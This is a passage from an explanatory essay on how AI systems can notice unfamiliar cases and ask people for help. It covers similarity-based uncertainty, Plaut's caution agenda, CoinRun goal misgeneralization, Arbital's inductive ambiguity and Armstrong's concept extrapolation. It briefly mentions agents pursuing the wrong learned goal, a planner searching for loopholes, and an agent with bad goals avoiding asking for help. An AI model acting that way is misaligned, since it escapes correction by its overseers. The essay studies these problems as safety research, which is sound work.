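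The evidence that human-like models are also harder to fool is weaker. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, attacked 118 vision models with image changes that people can barely see. Average agreement with human behaviour explained only 7 percent of the variation in how well models resisted the weakest attacks, and had no statistically significant relation to resistance against stronger ones. Some individual tests predicted resistance much better, especially tests of whether a model relies on texture or shape. This suggests that the way a model resembles people matters more than how closely it resembles them on average.

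Resistance to attack does not make models more human-like either. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), 17 of the most attack-resistant models agreed with people on 61 to 73 percent of judgments, when the highest agreement possible given human consistency was an estimated 86 to 88 percent. Among these 17, the more resistant models were no closer to people. Developers who worry about a planner that searches for loopholes therefore also need other protection.

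The best evidence that representational alignment makes teaching more efficient comes from an experiment in which machines taught people. In *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching* (Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues, 2024), a machine teacher revealed one labelled example of each class on a grid of objects, and a human student labelled the rest. The student's grid could be arranged differently from the teacher's. Across 480 participants, students did about as well with a teacher that mislabelled 40 percent of the objects but whose grid had an alignment of 0.8 with theirs as with a perfectly accurate teacher whose grid had an alignment of 0.3.

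The advantage was less clear when each class filled a column of the grid. The researchers think people strongly expected a different pattern, and several participants labelled the grid as if they were laying tiles. So a teacher and a student can agree on where all the items are and still disagree about how the categories divide them, as with the square of four acts on the ward.

### Noticing an unfamiliar case

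The Gaussian process method that predicts a verdict from similarities also gives a variance, which measures how uncertain the prediction is:

k** − k*ᵀK⁻¹k*

Here k** is the new case's similarity to itself, which is 1. The second term measures how much information the judged cases give about the new one. The variance ranges from 1, when they give no information about it, to 0, when they determine it completely.

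Suppose a family asks the care assistant to go on writing a patient's letters after her death, in her style. People rate this as only 0.1 similar to opening a letter and 0.1 similar to sorting envelopes, which are 0.2 similar to each other. The variance is

1 − (0.1² + 0.1² − 2 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1) / (1 − 0.2²) = 0.98

If developers tell the assistant to stop whenever the variance exceeds 0.9, it will ask someone before writing anything.

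Human ratings can also prevent unnecessary questions. A measure that compares camera images might treat a bright blue envelope as something new. If people rate opening a blue envelope as 0.98 similar to opening a white one and 0.2 similar to sorting, the variance is only 0.04 and the assistant doesn't need to ask. Muttenthaler and colleagues found some support for this use of similarity. They compared models' uncertainty about triplets with people's response times on the same triplets, taking slow answers as a sign that people were unsure. For broadly different categories, the correlation was at most 0.18 before the models were trained on human similarity and about 0.5 afterwards.

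The scanner is a harder case. The patient's earlier ratings, 0.7 similar to opening and 0.3 to sorting, gave a prediction of −0.5. The clerk's ratings were the reverse and gave +0.5. The variance is 0.48 with either set of ratings. If negative values count as wrong, the probability that scanning is wrong is 76 percent under the patient's ratings and 24 percent under the clerk's.

The variance depends only on the similarities, so it cannot show that a measure compares cases in the wrong respect, and a wrong measure can make the system certain. In the vault example, the measure based on appearance and the measure based on the diamond's location both give the faked picture a variance of zero, although they lead to opposite verdicts.

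The disagreement shows up in the variance if the system keeps more than one measure, but someone first has to notice that there are two worth keeping. With equal weight on the patient's and the clerk's ratings, the average prediction for scanning is 0, and the variance rises from 0.48 to 0.73 because the gap between the two predictions adds 0.25.

### Caution as a research agenda

Benjamin Plaut, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, has built a wider safety agenda on the idea that systems should notice unfamiliar situations. *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered table. If the robot later finds a vase there, its training is consistent with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral. More training could cover vases, but not everything else that might appear on a table, and people cannot watch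 every robot all the time. Plaut concludes that the robot should recognize its own uncertainty and then ask for help or do something safe.

Trial and error is not a safe way to learn when a mistake can't be undone. Plaut imagines an agent with two actions, one of which leads to a good outcome forever and the other to a bad one. The agent can't find out which is which without risking the permanent bad outcome. He and his colleagues proved that an agent can avoid this problem if it has a mentor to ask for help. In the long run, the agent performs nearly as well as the mentor, and the rate at which it asks for help falls towards zero.

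The proof assumes that what the agent knows about one situation carries over to similar ones, less reliably as the similarity decreases. A related result, for agents without a mentor, assumes that the value of acting cannot drop suddenly with distance. If a familiar act is worth 1 and value falls by at most 2 per unit of distance, any act within half a unit is worth at least 0. This guarantee holds only if the map already separates acts whose values differ, and the clerk's map may place scanning very close to sorting even though the patient thinks scanning is far worse.

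Plaut discusses a similar case with X-rays. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot normally carry about the same risk of cancer, but he says that if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a better encoding would treat the two spots as dissimilar. Goodman would ask how anyone could choose that encoding without first knowing about the jump. Plaut replies that the agent doesn't need an explicit encoding, only some way to detect unfamiliar situations. He says it is an open question whether the usual detection methods amount to measuring distance on a suitable map.

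His team's experiments give reason for doubt. They used CoinRun, a video game that *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) had adapted to show agents learning the wrong goal. During training the coin is always at the right end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward. When researchers move the coin, agents still avoid the obstacles skilfully, but they run past the coin and stop at the wall.

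Plaut's team let the agent hand control to a mentor. Several sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than asking for help at random. In one of the two best methods, the agent asked when it was unsure of its next move. In the other, it had a fixed chance of asking at every step, which works because an agent that is still playing after a long time has probably missed the coin. Asking late is harmless in CoinRun because running to the wall does no damage, but an assistant that reads letters for an hour before asking has already done harm.

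Results with language models were more encouraging. The team told 12 models that they could abandon a task and should do so in certain cases, such as when they could not rule out harm. Over 144 simulated tasks, average safety scores rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Plaut acknowledges that the models may have responded more to the general emphasis on safety than to the option of quitting. He also accepts that an agent with bad goals would avoid asking for help. He therefore proposes training agents to be uncertain about their goals from the start, so that they have a reason to ask.

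### Choosing what to ask

Stopping helps only if the system then asks something useful. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* uses an old fable to illustrate this difficulty. A program was trained to recognize tanks in photographs, but all the pictures with tanks were taken on sunny days and all those without on cloudy days, so it learned to recognize brightness instead.

If this program queries people about the cases that are hardest for it to classify, it will show them meaningless patterns of medium brightness, and they will answer "no tank" every time. The program will then classify only very bright pictures as containing tanks. Its queries are useless because they are all chosen as if brightness were what matters. A person would notice that the photographs fit two ideas and ask which one the teacher meant. Arbital calls this kind of situation an inductive ambiguity.

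An assistant that always asked about the case with the highest variance would also choose badly, since it would ask about letters from the dead before it asked about the scanner. It does better to look for cases on which plausible rules disagree:

| Question for the patient | If the rule is "do not open letters" | If the rule is "do not learn private contents without permission" |
|---|---|---|
| May the assistant tear open another sealed letter and read it? | no | no |
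| May it sort tomorrow's envelopes? | yes | yes |
| May it slit open an envelope that you know is empty? | no | yes |
| May it read a letter whose envelope came unstuck in the post? | yes | no |

Only the last two of the four questions separate the rules, and only the one about the unstuck envelope settles the verdict on scanning. Reading the letter in that envelope exposes its contents without breaking a seal, as scanning does, so her answer carries over to scanning under any rule that depends only on those two features. That includes a rule that forbids both breaking seals and learning secrets. If each mismatched feature halves the similarity, as in the earlier square of four acts, the variance for scanning is 0.60 after the verdicts on opening and sorting. A verdict on the empty envelope lowers it only to 0.56, while a verdict on the unstuck one lowers it to zero.

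A developer could have asked this question in 1937, without a scanner. It may still miss something, since the patient might object to machines in particular or think a badly glued letter is partly the sender's fault.

Similarity ratings can help find such questions when nobody has written down the rival rules. The patient's and the clerk's ratings give opposite predictions for scanning, so a system that keeps both sets can search for the acts on which they differ most. If the patient and the clerk then give different answers about the unstuck letter, the ward at least knows what they disagree about and can decide whose view should count.

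Arbital also suggests ways for a system to find a second rule by itself. It could set aside the rule it has learned and check whether it can learn a different one from the same examples. Or it could look for what the positive examples have in common that the rule leaves out. An assistant that had learned to avoid broken seals might find that every forbidden act had also exposed a secret. However, a system can find only the rules that its own categories can express.

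A commenter on the Arbital page objects that a fairly sophisticated system could already predict what people would say about both kinds of photograph, so the real problem is motivating it to ask. The reply is that a system that learns by induction what a "user" is and what users want can't rely on already knowing either. It can use easier conclusions to reach harder ones, but developers have to consider how far they can trust the easier ones.

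### Armstrong's programme

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to make a system find the ambiguity and ask about it. In the game *CoinRun*, they let an agent explore 50 levels with the coin in random places and no reward. Their algorithm compared what the agent saw with its training and produced two candidate goals, reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. It could then show a person a high-scoring picture for each goal and ask which was correct. The researchers tested each version on 50,000 new levels.

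| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right with random jumps | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| Pursues the average of the two candidate goals | 65.4% |
| Pursues the goal that a person chose | 71.7% |

Half of the improvement over standard training required no human input, because an agent that pursues both goals usually gets the coin on its way to the wall. The other half came from a person choosing once between two pictures. The algorithm still needed a person to show which goal was intended, but it reduced that task to a question anyone could answer.

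The example is also small, with one game and two obvious candidates. The algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders can't examine how it finds them. Developers can use a simpler remedy, varying the coin's position during training, but only if they suspect that position matters. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it wherever it was placed.

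Armstrong (2026) proposes a much larger programme in *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, which divides value generalization into three skills. The system has to recognize when a situation is new in a way that bears on values, work out which features should decide the matter, and reach a good decision that it then criticizes and improves with outside feedback.

Almost every situation is new in some way, so a system that stopped for every novelty would never finish a task. In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong gives the example of a car in a slightly different colour, which is still obviously a car. At the other extreme, some changes of ontology leave it unclear what to do.

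The distinction seems right, but applying it takes some knowledge of values. An assistant needs some idea of what patients care about to tell that the scanner matters and the envelope's colour doesn't. That needn't be circular, because a rough idea may be enough to decide when to ask. The assistant could ask when plausible rules conflict. Both rules about letters treat blue and white envelopes alike, but they conflict over scanning. "Do not open white letters" would make colour matter too, so this test depends on which rules count as plausible. Human similarity ratings are useful evidence here, since people who find the two envelopes almost identical are unlikely to follow that rule.

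Armstrong expects the research to make AI systems more capable as well as safer. A scientist can drop a concept such as vital force when it stops being useful, but a system meant to prevent suffering has to keep some concept of suffering however its picture of the world changes. He thinks a method for preserving such concepts would also help systems understand the world, but that better understanding probably wouldn't help with values. He therefore wants to develop the method while systems are weaker, preferably inside a company that can keep dangerous results private. Secrecy might limit misuse, but it would make the claims harder for other researchers to check.

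He says the case for the programme rests on a judgement call that it makes sense to treat so many problems as one. He also warns that success on a benchmark can be misleading. His team's algorithm separated tanks from darkness in a recreation of the old fable, but an ordinary image classifier could do the same if trained on enough pictures of tanks. A fair test for the ward would mix harmless novelties, such as blue envelopes, with new ways of learning secrets, keep both out of training, and count how often the assistant stopped for each.
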